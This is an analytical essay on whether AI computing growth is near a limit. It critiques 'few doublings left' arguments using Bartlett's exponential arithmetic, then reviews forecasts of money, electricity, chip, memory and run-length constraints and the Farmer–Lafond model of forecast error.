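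The two formulas give nearly the same answer for world oil in 1973. In figures from Bartlett's lecture *Arithmetic, Population and Energy*, people had used 300 billion barrels out of a total of 2,000 billion, were using 20 billion a year, and had increased their use by about 7% a year for a century. The first formula gives 27 years and the second 28, so continued growth at that rate would have exhausted the oil around 2000.

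Each formula requires a fixed ceiling, measured in the same units as the growing quantity. The analyst must also know what share of that ceiling is already used, and growth must continue at the same rate until the quantity reaches it.

The best point in favour of the few-doublings argument is that large errors in K have little effect on the date it gives. As with the S-curve, a tenfold error moves the date by only 3.3 doublings, or about 17 months for training compute, and a tenfold error in x has the same effect. If the resource is finite and growth is fast, it is therefore a weak objection to say that the limit is nowhere near because someone has underestimated the resource several times over.

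The second proviso is easy to miss. The date depends only slightly on the ceiling if the quantity keeps growing quickly all the way there, and few quantities do. At 7% a year, a tenfold error in the amount of oil would move the date by 33 years. Bartlett's lecture gives an example from a period of still slower growth. When he fitted a bell-shaped curve to world oil production, the peak came in 2004 if the total was 2,000 billion barrels and in 2030 if it was twice that.

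A moving ceiling changes the answer too. If K grows by a factor h each year while x grows by a factor g, the time until they meet is:

time remaining = ln(K / x) / (ln g − ln h)

Suppose capacity grows 2.5× a year and is five doublings below its ceiling. If the ceiling is fixed, capacity reaches it in 3.8 years. If the ceiling rises 40% a year, about as fast as AI chips gain in energy efficiency, capacity takes six years. If the ceiling rises as fast as capacity, capacity never reaches it.

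### From the bottle to AI compute

The table checks the four requirements for the bottle and for four real quantities.

| Quantity | Ceiling in the same units | Ceiling fixed | Share used known | Growth steady |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bacteria in the bottle | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, by assumption |
| World oil extracted | Yes, in barrels | No | Roughly | No, it slowed in the 1970s |
| One human genome sequenced | Yes, in base pairs | Yes | Yes | No |
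| Largest set of public training text | Yes, in tokens | Roughly | Roughly | Uncertain |
| AI computing capacity | None established | Unknown | No | Roughly, so far |

Even the bottle meets every requirement only because Bartlett set it up that way. Real bacteria multiply more slowly as they use up their nutrients. Bartlett's expiry dates for fuels showed where steady growth would lead, and he warned that they were "not predictions of the future". He expected the extraction of a nonrenewable resource to rise, peak and fall, but thought extraction of a renewable one, such as timber, could follow an S-curve with a long plateau.

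For oil, both the estimated ceiling and the growth rate changed. *The Limits to Growth* listed 455 billion barrels of known reserves, which would last 20 years with consumption growing 3.9% a year, or 50 years if the reserves were five times as large. Bartlett's figure for the oil remaining in 1973, which included undiscovered oil, was nearly four times those known reserves. The argument that consumption could not keep growing at 7% a year was correct, but the growth ended for a reason other than the size of the resource. It stopped in the 1970s, when the OPEC countries raised their prices, long before the world had used half of Bartlett's 2,000 billion barrels.

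Sequencing the human genome is a better example of filling something, because the genome has a fixed length of about 3 billion base pairs, the units of the genetic code. A project that had sequenced 1% of it and doubled its total every year would need about 6.6 more years to finish. Progress can still slow before the end. In 2003, the Human Genome Project announced that it had finished, but about 8% of the genome was still missing, mostly repetitive stretches that were hard to read. Other researchers filled most of the gaps only in 2022.

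Sequencing continued to grow after the genome was finished. Edge's *Moore's Law*, an essay against using the law as a model of progress, notes that the cost of sequencing a genome fell from $3 billion in 2000 to so little that the organisers of a prize for the first $1,000 genome cancelled it in 2013. The ceiling applied only to the one task, and the machines that completed it could then sequence more people and other species. Computers can also be used for other work once they finish a task, so completing any particular task puts no ceiling on computing capacity.

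Public text is the closest thing Toback names to a bottle that growth could fill. He cites *Will we run out of data?*, by Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI, which estimates that developers could exhaust the stock of high-quality public text between 2026 and 2032. The stock and the training sets are both measurable in tokens, so an analyst can calculate K / x, the ratio of the stock to the largest training set. The wide range of dates reflects how uncertain that ratio is. If the largest training set doubled every year, a six-year difference would mean a 64-fold difference in the ratio. The ceiling is also only roughly fixed, because people keep writing and developers disagree about which text is good enough to use.

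Text can't be exhausted the way oil can, because a token that has trained one model can train the next. Brynjolfsson and McAfee observe more generally that information isn't used up when people consume it. The relevant x is therefore the size of the largest single training set, and adding up the text used by all models ever trained would overstate how close developers are to the limit. They reach it when one training set contains all the text worth using, and even then they can train on it again.

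The number of doublings left in the supply of text can also differ from the number left in compute. Suppose that training sets can still grow 16-fold, which is four doublings. If developers increase the number of parameters in the same proportion, training compute, which depends on parameters times tokens, grows 256-fold, or eight doublings, by the time the text runs out. After that, they could keep adding parameters, repeat the text or have models generate new data, as AlphaGo Zero did by playing against itself. These choices all use more compute but may give worse returns, so a shortage of text could reduce demand for extra compute without making it impossible to use.

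Compute has no established K. Toback gives a doubling time for training compute but doesn't say how many FLOP or chips would fill the bottle. He also moves from training compute to superintelligence and then to economic and "cognitive displacement", which need not all grow at the same rate. To predict saturation, he advises calculating the doubling time of AI's capabilities, but that supplies only T, and the formula also needs K and x to give a date.

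Bartlett told his audiences not to believe any forecast of how long a resource would last until they had repeated the calculation themselves. Readers can repeat the calculation for Toback's claim only if they supply the missing number. Epoch AI estimates that makers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. If that was 3% of the maximum, the maximum would be 640 million. If the stock kept tripling every year, as it did in 2025, it would reach that maximum in early 2029. A claim in this form would be worth arguing about, because its author would have to explain why the stock couldn't grow past 640 million, and later data could prove the claim wrong.

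*The Limits to Growth* dealt with a similar gap more carefully. Its charts of farmland and minerals show an upper limit, while those of carbon dioxide, mercury and other pollutants show exponential growth without one. The pollutant charts appear under the heading "Unknown upper limits" because nobody knew how much of each pollutant the environment could absorb. The book still recommended caution, since an unknown limit may be close. The limit on compute may also be close, so the absence of a known ceiling doesn't show that many doublings remain.

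The Edge essay goes too far in the other direction when it calls the digital world "not a finite resource, but an infinite realm of mathematical possibilities". There may be no limit to the calculations people could want, but carrying them out takes chips and electricity, which are finite at any given time.

### Why an exponential has no late stage

Every doubling adds more than all earlier growth combined. On the fourth square of the chessboard the ruler puts down 8 grains, one more than the 7 already there, and on the sixth he puts down 32 on top of 31. Without a known ceiling, people often look to the growth curve itself for signs that growth is near its end, and the size of the latest doubling is a popular one. Toback correctly says that the final doubling exceeds all earlier growth, but because this is also true of early doublings, it doesn't show that few remain.

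Bartlett quotes President Carter's remark that people used more oil in the 1950s than in all previous history, and did so again in the 1960s. Someone who took this in 1960 as a sign that few doublings remained would have seen the same sign in 1970, after consumption had doubled again. The same sign would have appeared in every doubling of compute since the trend began.

The reason is a property of the exponential formula. If a quantity grows by a factor g each year, then:

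x(t + s) = gˢ × x(t)

Moving a fixed number of years along an exponential curve multiplies every value by a constant, just as changing the unit of measurement does. Without numbers on the axes, no one could tell an early stretch of the curve from a late one. A logistic curve has a special point, its inflection, but the position of that point depends on K, the curve's upper limit.

The "knee", where an exponential seems to turn upward on an ordinary chart, depends on how the chart is drawn, and it disappears on a logarithmic axis. If readers see the knee where the line rises at 45 degrees on a square chart that covers W years and ends at the latest value, it is at 1 / (r × W) of the chart's full height, where r is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. For growth of 5× a year, r is 1.609. On a chart of the last six years, the knee is then at about 10% of the height, 17 months before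 the right-hand edge. On a chart of twelve years, it is at 5%, 22 months before the edge. A six-year chart ending in December 2020 would show the turn in the middle of 2019, and one ending in December 2026 would show it in the middle of 2025.

Counting doublings makes the middle of the chessboard seem less arbitrary, but the count depends on where it starts. McAfee, in *The Second Machine Age*, a set of slides for a talk, starts in 1958, when the US Bureau of Economic Analysis began tracking information technology. He assumes a doubling time of 18 months, so 32 doublings end in 2006. Kurzweil had reached the same square eleven years earlier. The table adds other starting points.

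| Start of the count | Doubling time | End of the 32nd doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Machines for the 1890 US census | 18 months | 1938 |
| Relay computers of the early 1940s (Kurzweil) | About 20 months | 1995 |
| US data on information technology, 1958 (McAfee) | 18 months | 2006 |
| The same data | 24 months | 2022 |
| AlexNet, 2012 | 3.4 months | 2021 |
| AlexNet, 2012 | 5.2 months | 2026 |

The first row uses Kurzweil's statement in the 1995 talk that computing has doubled every 18 months since the card-based machines of the 1890 census. By that count, it had doubled 70 times by 1995 and had passed the end of the 64-square board in 1986, when nothing special happened. Kurzweil's count from the 1940s is also imprecise. The New York Review of Books quotes a later book in which he again gives "about thirty-two doublings", although at 18 months each there should have been at least two more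 since the talk.

McAfee's starting date marks a change in how the US government classified investment, not an improvement in computers. This barely weakens his and Brynjolfsson's point that later doublings add far more computing power than early ones. But it means the statement "we are in the second half" contains no information about how much growth is left.

The supply of grain is a real limit in the story. Bartlett's lecture puts the full reward at roughly 400 times the world's 1990 wheat harvest. Since 400 is about 8.6 doublings, a ruler who owned that entire harvest would run out on the 56th square. With ten times as much wheat, he would run out on the 59th. Calculating either square requires knowing the size of the harvest, and it isn't enough to know how many squares are already filled or that the ruler has reached the second half of the board.

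### Growing stocks and frozen purchases

A large share of the world's AI computing capacity is very new, which can look like the last rush before a container fills. Suppose that additions grow 2.5× a year, as chip sales have done recently, and that owners retire nothing. If this year's additions are A, last year's were A / 2.5, those of the year before were A / 2.5², and so on. The total stock is:

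S = A × (1 + 1/2.5 + 1/2.5² + …) = A / (1 − 1/2.5)

When the stock grows 2.5× a year, this year's additions make up 1 − 1/2.5 of it, or 60%. For any steady annual growth factor g, the share is 1 − 1/g, which gives 29% at Moore's revised rate and 80% at 5× a year. The stock tripled in 2025, so about two-thirds of the capacity at the end of that year was less than a year old. These shares depend only on the growth rate, so they would be the same whether the stock had two doublings left, forty, or no limit.

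Rapid growth can also make it look as if buyers have more chips than they can use. Epoch AI estimates that if a chip takes one quarter to get from sale to operation, about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running. If it takes two quarters, about 12 million were. The delay alone would then have left between 20% and 40% of all the AI capacity ever sold idle. If sales were constant and chips had accumulated for several years, the same delay would affect a much smaller share.

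If purchases then stop growing, the stock's slowing growth is easy to mistake for saturation. In the earlier example, a stock of 100 units that gains 60 every year grows by a smaller percentage each year, although it has no ceiling.

Chips wear out, or become too slow to be worth their electricity. The table shows the same frozen purchases under three assumptions. The middle column assumes each unit lasts exactly five years. It starts at 99 because one of the original 100 units is already more than five years old. The last column assumes owners retire 20% of the stock every year. This follows how *The Limits to Growth* treats factories and machines: the more there are in use, the more wear out each year.

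| Year | Nothing retired | Each unit lasts five years | 20% of the stock retired yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| 1 | 160 | 157 | 140 |
| 2 | 220 | 214 | 172 |
| 3 | 280 | 264 | 198 |
| 4 | 340 | 300 | 218 |
| 5 | 400 | 300 | 234 |

If each unit lasts five years, capacity levels off at 300 units, because the stock then holds five years of purchases at 60 units a year, and every new unit replaces an old one. If 20% of the stock is retired each year instead, capacity approaches the same level more slowly. The level is the same because 20% of 300 is 60, which matches the yearly purchases. In general, the plateau equals the yearly additions times the average lifetime.

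An analyst who fitted an S-curve to the middle column might correctly estimate the ceiling at 300 but wrongly conclude that capacity had begun the period only 1.6 doublings from saturation. If buyers doubled their purchases to 120 units a year, capacity would start rising again and reach 600 five years later. If they halved their purchases to 30, it would fall to 150. A plateau of this kind lasts as long as buyers keep their purchases constant, and the capacity data don't show why they did so.

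While purchases grow quickly, few of them are replacements. At 2.5× growth a year, units more than five years old make up only 1% of everything ever installed. Once purchases have been flat for as long as a unit lasts, all of them are replacements. If units last five years, capacity can therefore go from rapid growth to none within five years simply because buyers stopped increasing their orders.

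Assuming flat purchases of computing power is also stricter than assuming flat spending. If a dollar buys 49% more performance each year, as it did on average from 2023 to 2025, buyers would have to cut their spending by about a third every year to keep additions constant. With constant spending, additions would still grow by 49% a year.

### Claims that compute data can support

Data on compute can show that growth has slowed, and figures for hardware purchases and lifetimes can show that capacity will level off if purchases stay the same. Such data can also support a claim that one part's share of the total is close to its maximum, because a share cannot exceed 100%.

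According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and they were increasing their compute faster than the rest of the world. If they started at 20% and quadrupled their compute every year while the world total tripled, their share would grow by a third each year and double about every 2.4 years. Going from 20% to 100% takes log₂(100 / 20), or about 2.32, doublings, so they would be using all of it in about 5.6 years.

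Here K is known, fixed and in the right units, so this late-stage claim is sound. The two companies' share would probably stop growing before it reached K, though, because other users would not give up all their chips. The claim does not imply a ceiling on compute. Once the two companies could no longer increase their share, their compute would still grow 3× a year instead of 4×, the same rate as everyone else's.

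A claim that total compute is at 11:55, or has only a few doublings left, requires an estimate of the ceiling, K, from outside the compute data. Electricity, the other limit Toback names, could provide one, but that ceiling would rise as chips became more efficient. A chip that is 40% more efficient performs 40% more operations with the same power.

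## The view that AI compute will slow when money, power and chips run short

Training compute has grown about 5× a year since 2020, while performance per dollar has grown about 1.5× a year. Developers have made up the difference by spending more. The supply-side view is that this can't continue for long, because spending that multiplies every year soon exceeds what any company, and eventually any economy, can pay. This argument depends on showing that the inputs grow more slowly than training compute and that developers are running out of ways to close the gap. It doesn't require an estimate of how much computation the world could ever perform.

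### A forecast for 2026

In *AI and Compute*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn and Musser (2022) calculated when the spending would become implausible. They extended OpenAI's 2018 trend, in which the training compute of the largest models doubled every 3.4 months, and priced the compute at Google's rental rates for its AI chips. At those rates, with the chips running at full speed, training GPT-3 would have cost about $1.65 million. They thought $4.6 million was more realistic, but used the lower figure to avoid exaggerating the problem. Even so, the largest model on the trend line soon cost more than some very expensive projects.

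| Comparison | Cost | When the trend line passes it |
|---|---|---|
| National Ignition Facility, a laser laboratory | $3.5 billion | October 2022 |
| Search for the Higgs boson | $13.25 billion | May 2023 |
| A year of the Apollo programme, at the same share of GDP | About $450 billion | October 2024 |
| Everything the US produces in a year | US GDP | June 2026 |

Cheaper computing would only slightly delay the date when the cost passed US GDP. That would happen in November 2026 if the compute that a dollar buys doubled every four years, and in May 2027 if it doubled every two. Chips would run out sooner. Lohn and Musser estimated that about 35 million AI chips reached data centres each year and lasted three years. By December 2025, a single model on the trend line would need all of them for three years, and ten times as many chips would delay that by only a year. Lohn and Musser concluded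 that the trend would break by about early 2025 at the latest, if it hadn't already, and that growth would probably slow rather than stop.

They were right that the trend would break, but it had already broken before they wrote. GPT-3 used less than a fifth of the compute that the trend line predicted. By July 2025 the line had reached about 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP, roughly a thousand times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, so no one paid the costs in the table.

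The doubling time of 3.4 months caused most of the error in the dates. If the cost starts at GPT-3's and doubles every 5.2 months, it reaches US GDP in late 2030, even if prices never fall. Using 3.4 months instead of 5.2 shortens the time remaining by about a third, which changes the dates far more than a tenfold error in the supply of chips would.

### Where the fivefold growth comes from

The compute used in a training run equals its cost times the compute each dollar buys. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training frontier models grows 3.5× a year. Multiplying this by the 1.49× annual growth in price-performance gives 5.2×, close to the measured 5× growth in compute. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for about three-quarters of the growth.

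The growth comes from more chips, faster chips and longer runs. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* measured the growth in the number and speed of chips by fitting trends to 57 machines, each among the world's ten fastest when it opened between 2019 and early 2025.

| Leading AI supercomputers | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.6× |
| Performance per chip | 1.6× |
| Total performance | 2.5× |
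| Hardware cost | 1.9× |
| Electric power | 2.0× |
| Performance per watt | 1.34× |

The length of the longest training runs also grew 1.4× a year, which brings total growth to about 3.6× a year. This is less than fivefold partly because the list includes government machines, which grew more slowly. The performance of company-owned machines grew 3.0× a year when rated at the fastest number format each chip supports. Multiplied by the growth in run length, that gives 4.2× a year, the same as Epoch AI's estimate for frontier training compute from 2018 to 2024.

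How much of the growth in compute comes from spending is less certain. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, estimates that training costs grow 2.5× a year and GPU price-performance 1.3×. Multiplied together, these rates give about 3.3× a year, well below the report's figure of 4× to 5× for training compute. Trends fitted to different models and years don't have to multiply exactly, but this gap is large enough to change estimates of how long the money would last.

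### How far money can go

The same report put the compute cost of a frontier training run at hundreds of millions of dollars, so another year of growth would bring the largest runs to around $1 billion. If costs keep growing 3.5× a year, the time until a single run costs $1 trillion is:

ln 1,000 / ln 3.5 = 5.5 years

At 2.5× a year it would take 7.5 years. A trillion dollars is about 3% of US GDP.

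Over the 5.5 years, price-performance would rise about ninefold and spending a thousandfold, so training compute would grow 9,000-fold. If spending then stopped growing, compute would grow only ninefold over the next 5.5 years, and its doubling time would lengthen from about five months to 1.7 years. Growth would slow drastically but remain exponential, with no sign of saturation.

Spending would more likely keep pace with the economy than stop growing. If spending rose 3% a year, training compute would double about every 19 months, or every 28 months if chip price-performance improved only 1.3× a year. In an earlier projection, Epoch AI expected a doubling time of well over 20 months once budgets grew only as fast as the economy.

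Funding could fall short before a run costs $1 trillion. The cost of a run covers only the time it occupies the chips, but someone has to buy the chips. If chips last five years and a run takes nine months, the run uses 15% of their lifetime. A $1 trillion run would then need $6.7 trillion of hardware. Hardware worth $1 trillion would support a run costing $150 billion, which is only four years away if the cost of a run grows 3.5× a year. The owner could rent out the chips for the rest of their lifetime, but would still have to raise the money to buy them first.

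### Capital spending and cash

Much of this hardware belongs to hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centres. According to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), capital spending by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta exceeded $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. In October the four companies forecast a total of $720 billion to $740 billion for the year, up from about $640 billion in January. The top of the range was $745 billion in July, before Microsoft cut its forecast by $5 billion because other companies delivered capacity late.

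The total is approximate. *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, describes Microsoft's $170 billion as guidance for the financial year ending in June 2027. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) uses a broader count and puts first-quarter spending at $156 billion, compared with about $133 billion implied by Fitzgerald's totals. In June, Epoch AI's trend implied spending of $770 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027. Neither count shows investment slowing. Alphabet's finance chief also expects a large increase in 2027.

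The strain is clearer in the companies' cash flow. ynet's *אלפבית פספסה התחזיות לרבעון ושרפה מזומנים בקצב גבוה*, from the same earnings season, says that Alphabet burned cash faster than analysts expected as it expanded its cloud capacity. Microsoft's free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, fell 27% to $18.6 billion. According to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*, Bank of America estimates that hyperscalers could spend up to $1,163 billion in 2027, about $163 billion more than their operations bring in. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle sold $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026.

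Capital spending that grows faster than cash flow takes up a rising share of it. If spending starts at half of operating cash flow and grows 70% a year while cash flow grows 20%, it will consume all of the cash flow in two years. After that, companies must borrow, raise money from shareholders or slow the growth in spending. Loans can postpone the limit, but 聯合新聞網 reports that rising interest rates have made investors doubt whether the smaller cloud companies can afford them.

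A company can also speed up growth temporarily by spending a larger share of its capital budget on chips. About 75% of Microsoft's latest quarterly capital spending went on short-lived equipment, mainly processors, compared with 50% a year earlier. Total spending rose about 30%, so spending on this equipment nearly doubled. Microsoft cannot repeat that shift, because raising the share from 75% to 100% would increase equipment spending by only a third and leave nothing for the buildings that house the chips.

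Rising revenue could keep delaying the point at which money runs short. Google Cloud's revenue doubled over the year, and Microsoft's Azure cloud revenue grew 48%, faster than Microsoft's capital spending. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and was approaching $45 billion by May. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (August 2026) used Anthropic's expansion to argue that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle, although the largest developers' plans cost far more than their profits.

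Revenue can pay for expansion only if enough is left after costs. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) points out that AI companies spend more on compute as they win more customers, and often have to buy it before they know what demand will be. A company that overestimates demand is left with expensive idle chips. Revenue growth is therefore good evidence that spending can keep rising for now, but weaker evidence that spending can grow a thousandfold.

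### Electricity, packaging and memory

A developer with enough money still needs electricity for the chips. In 2019 the leading AI supercomputer, Summit at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, required 13 megawatts. By March 2025, Colossus, xAI's data centre in Memphis, required about 300 megawatts. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* calculated that if the trends continued, the leading machine in June 2030 would have two million chips, cost $200 billion in hardware and need 9 gigawatts. That is about the output of nine nuclear reactors, and more than any existing industrial site uses. The paper therefore predicts that power will become the main constraint, ahead of money and chips.

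So far, the largest sites have kept up with the projection. Power that doubled every year from 300 megawatts would reach about 950 megawatts in November 2026, and Epoch AI says the largest data centres are now approaching a gigawatt. Computing capacity that grew 2.5× a year from Colossus's 200,000 chips would reach about 0.9 million H100-equivalents, and Colossus 2, the successor to Colossus, has an estimated 1.5 million. The comparison is rough because the two sources may convert chips to H100-equivalents differently. It also covers only 20 months, and the hardest part of the projection, growing from one gigawatt to nine, is still ahead.

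The difficulty is delivering so much power to one place, rather than the world's total supply. Epoch AI's 2030 report puts AI at between 1.2% and 2.4% of world electricity demand by the end of the decade. Companies can generate power on site with gas turbines, or with solar panels and batteries. They can also divide a training run among several data centres, as Google reportedly did for Gemini 1.0 and OpenAI for GPT-4.5. A developer that does this no longer needs 9 gigawatts at one site, but still needs that much in total.

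The supply of chips is also limited. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* cites an estimate that annual production of AI chips will grow between 1.3× and 2× a year until 2030. If each year's chips are also 1.6× as fast as the previous year's, the compute they add will grow between 2.1× and 3.2× a year. The current growth rate of 2.5× is within that range, but 5× is far above it.

One bottleneck is advanced packaging, which joins a processor and stacks of fast memory on a shared base so that data can move quickly between them. A manufacturer with enough finished processors still can't ship them until they are packaged. A shortage of packaging capacity at the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC held back Nvidia's sales in 2023, and TSMC responded by adding more.

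Memory is another bottleneck. It accounts for nearly two-thirds of the component costs of AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, so doubling memory prices would raise those costs by almost two-thirds. The price of one common type of computer memory rose from $110 to $415 between May and December 2025, according to the blogger Alderson. High prices encourage manufacturers to build factories, but these take years to increase supply. Alderson expects supply to improve in 2028, when many new factories open.

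Capital spending figures partly reflect higher component prices. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, named memory and storage costs among the reasons its spending will rise faster in the first half of 2027. If server prices rise by 20%, a company that spends 20% more gets no additional capacity.

### Construction and run length

Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about 2.1 years to build. If sales of AI computing capacity keep growing 2.5× a year, they will increase almost sevenfold in that time. Builders therefore have to commit long before they know whether customers will want that much capacity. Changes in investment also take time to show up in new capacity. If investors lost confidence now, sites already under construction could keep opening until 2028.

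Developers can increase training compute by running the same chips for longer. Epoch AI finds that the training time of frontier language models has grown about 1.4× a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 1.3× to 1.5×. But a very long run commits a developer to the chips and methods available at the start, and a rival that starts later with better ones can overtake it.

A simple model balances the extra computing time against the cost of starting earlier. If algorithms improve by a factor a each year and hardware price-performance by a factor h, the run that achieves most by a given date lasts:

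longest useful run = 1 / (ln a + ln h) years

With Epoch AI's estimates of a = 3 and h = 1.35, this gives 0.715 years, or 8.6 months. Epoch AI's 90% interval is 6.1 to 14.2 months. Faster progress shortens the longest useful run, because waiting brings a larger gain. Training times would reach the limit around May 2027, with an interval of August 2025 to September 2029. If developers ignored the limit, their runs would last a year by about 2028 on these figures. On the figures in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, which has the largest runs lasting 16 months in 2030, they would last a year by around 2029.

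Training runs may already have stopped getting longer. Epoch AI's 2030 report cites recent accounts that frontier runs had settled at around two months, well below the trend. If runs stay the same length, training compute would grow about 3.6× a year instead of 5×, doubling every 6.5 months, unless developers added chips faster.

### One run's share of the world's chips

Training compute can grow faster than the supply of chips only while each frontier run uses a larger share of them or lasts longer. Epoch AI's 2030 report estimated that such a run used about 2.5% of installed capacity. Lohn and Musser's trend line had projected that, by the time that report was published, a single model would use nearly every chip in every data centre. There was much more room for growth than they had calculated, but it is still limited.

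Suppose runs stop getting longer, training compute grows 5× a year and the world's installed capacity grows 2.5×. The share of that capacity needed for one run then doubles every year. Starting from 2.5% in 2025, it reaches 100% after 5.3 years, around the start of 2031. In practice the limit would come sooner, because companies also need chips to serve users and run experiments. If no run could use more than a quarter of the world's capacity, the limit would arrive around the start of 2029. If capacity also kept tripling every year, as it did in 2025, the limit would arrive in 2030 instead.

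Once the share stops rising, training compute can grow only as fast as the supply of chips. That supply now grows 2.5× a year, and at that rate training compute would double every nine months instead of every five. Epoch AI calculated in May 2026 that capital spending on AI would then have to more than double every year, even with better chips, to keep the leading developers' total compute growing 4× a year.

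If price-performance keeps improving 1.49× a year, spending would have to grow 4 / 1.49, or about 2.7×, a year for compute to keep growing 4×. Epoch AI assumes spending of perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, which would grow to about $19 trillion in 2030, more than half of today's US GDP. It concludes that this would be feasible only if AI greatly sped up economic growth. Even without that speedup, it does not expect progress to hit a "wall", because companies could still train new models with the chips they have.

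Serving users may already be taking up the available chips. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculated how many tokens a second Nvidia's 3.4 million most recent chips could produce with Kimi K2.6, a large open model. These chips make up about 40% of the world's AI computing capacity. After theoretical speeds were adjusted to match 111 benchmark runs of a closely related model, the total was 20 billion tokens a second for short requests, but only 500 million for requests with 128,000 tokens of input, which are common in long programming sessions. Rough estimates of demand ranged from 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second.

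Demand appeared to be growing about 10× a year and capacity 3.4×. At those rates, even if capacity started at five times demand, demand would catch up in 18 months. But the demand figures combine tokens from small and large models, and Epoch AI stresses that they are highly uncertain. As smaller models improve, they can also take over work that once needed larger ones.

Alphabet's latest figure shows slower growth. According to ynet, Alphabet's models now process nearly 32 billion tokens a minute, about four times as many as a year ago. This count is probably narrower than the one Epoch AI used, since Google had already claimed a higher total across all its platforms. It also measures usage, which can't grow faster than capacity during a shortage, even if demand does.

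Prices are a better guide to whether chips are short. By May 2026, the hourly cost of renting a GPU had risen about 30% since the start of the year, and Anthropic had reduced customers' quotas at busy times. This suggests that chips were short, but also that customers would pay for more of them, which gives companies a reason to keep investing.

### The case for growth until 2030

Epoch AI's 2030 report argues that the trends in compute, investment, data, hardware and energy can all continue until the end of the decade. It treats continued growth as the default and looks for an obstacle large enough to stop it. Developers' revenues had been growing about 3× a year. At that rate they would reach hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030, enough to justify clusters costing $200 billion. Companies' spending plans already matched the trend until 2028. Where public text runs short, Epoch AI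 expects developers to use images, video and model-generated data.

The argument's weakest point is that its assumptions depend on one another. Investment will continue if better models earn enough money, but that investment is supposed to produce the better models. The report calls this its largest uncertainty and lists a change in investors' mood as one of the most credible reasons for a slowdown. A loss of confidence could reduce spending even if chips, power and data were still available.

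Optimists have a better record than pessimists on engineering limits. In 2022, Lohn and Musser reported that some experts doubted whether developers could spread the training of models like GPT-3 over many more processors. One of the largest models of the time used 4,480 GPUs, and by 2025 the Colossus supercomputer had 200,000 chips. Lohn and Musser also wrote that the gains from using numbers with fewer bits were close to their practical limit. GPT-3 used 16-bit numbers, and developers have since moved some training to 8-bit ones.

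Engineers could remove those obstacles because each was a problem with a particular technique. But they cannot raise a training run's share of the world's chips above 100%, and better techniques can only get more out of each dollar in a budget. Those limits will rise faster only if the supply of chips or the economy grows faster.

The 2030 report forecasts that the largest models will use about 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030. Starting from Grok 4's estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in July 2025, training compute would have to grow by an average of 3.2× a year to reach that level by the start of 2030, or 2.6× a year by the end. The forecast could therefore come true even if growth in training compute slowed almost to the current growth rate of chip sales.

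## How far past growth can be extrapolated

Extending a straight line on a logarithmic chart produces a forecast but no margin of error. The interval analysts publish with a doubling time shows how closely past data determine the slope, but does not include the chance that growth will later speed up or slow down. Some forecasters have tried to account for that chance by measuring how far similar forecasts missed in the past. Others estimate how long a trend will last from its age alone.

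### Shocks that accumulate

An ordinary regression treats the data as a fixed line plus noise. If memory chips are unusually expensive one year, it attributes this to a temporary disturbance and expects the price to return to the line. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, used a model in which there is no line to return to:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Here yₜ is the natural logarithm of a technology's cost in year t, μ is the drift (the average yearly change) and nₜ is a random shock. Statisticians call this a random walk with drift. Each shock carries forward, so if chips turn out 30% more expensive than expected in one year, the forecast for every later year also rises by 30%.

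Farmer and Lafond collected yearly costs for 66 technologies, from milk and aluminium to transistors and DNA sequencing, and kept the 53 with statistically significant improvement. For each past date, they estimated the drift from the five preceding yearly changes and forecast costs up to 20 years ahead. This gave them 6,391 forecasts to compare with actual costs.

The errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the model predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large as independent yearly shocks would produce. A year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another, a pattern called autocorrelation. Farmer and Lafond therefore added a share θ of the previous year's shock to each shock. With θ = 0.63, the model matched the errors well over all 20 years, but they chose that value to fit those errors. Averaging separate estimates for each technology gave only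 0.25.

Some of the technologies in the test changed course during the period, and the results include the forecast errors this caused. Longer histories improved the forecasts, at least up to 16 yearly changes. Fewer than a third of the technologies had enough data to test beyond that. This is a reason to base forecasts on a long series rather than on the latest burst of growth.

But the choice of technologies probably makes the method look more accurate than it is. The 13 that were left out include crude oil, maize and nuclear power, whose cost rose. A forecaster at the start of those series could not have known that they would fail to improve, and might have extended a few years of falling costs into a long decline. Even among the 53, progress over the longest periods was somewhat slower than forecast, although for forecasts of up to 11 years the difference could be due to chance.

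### The size of the error

Without autocorrelation, the variance of the forecast error is:

variance = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

Here K is the yearly volatility (the standard deviation of the yearly changes in the logarithm), not the ceiling K of a logistic curve. The symbol τ is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the drift, so m = 7 requires eight annual figures. The standard error is the square root of the variance.

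The first term, K²τ, comes from future shocks. Each year adds a shock with variance K², and more past data can't reduce this variance. The second term comes from error in the estimated drift. The average of m shocks has variance K²/m, and extending the estimated slope for τ years multiplies its error by τ and the variance by τ². The two terms are equal when τ equals m. When the forecast covers more years than the data, the error in the slope contributes more variance than the future shocks.

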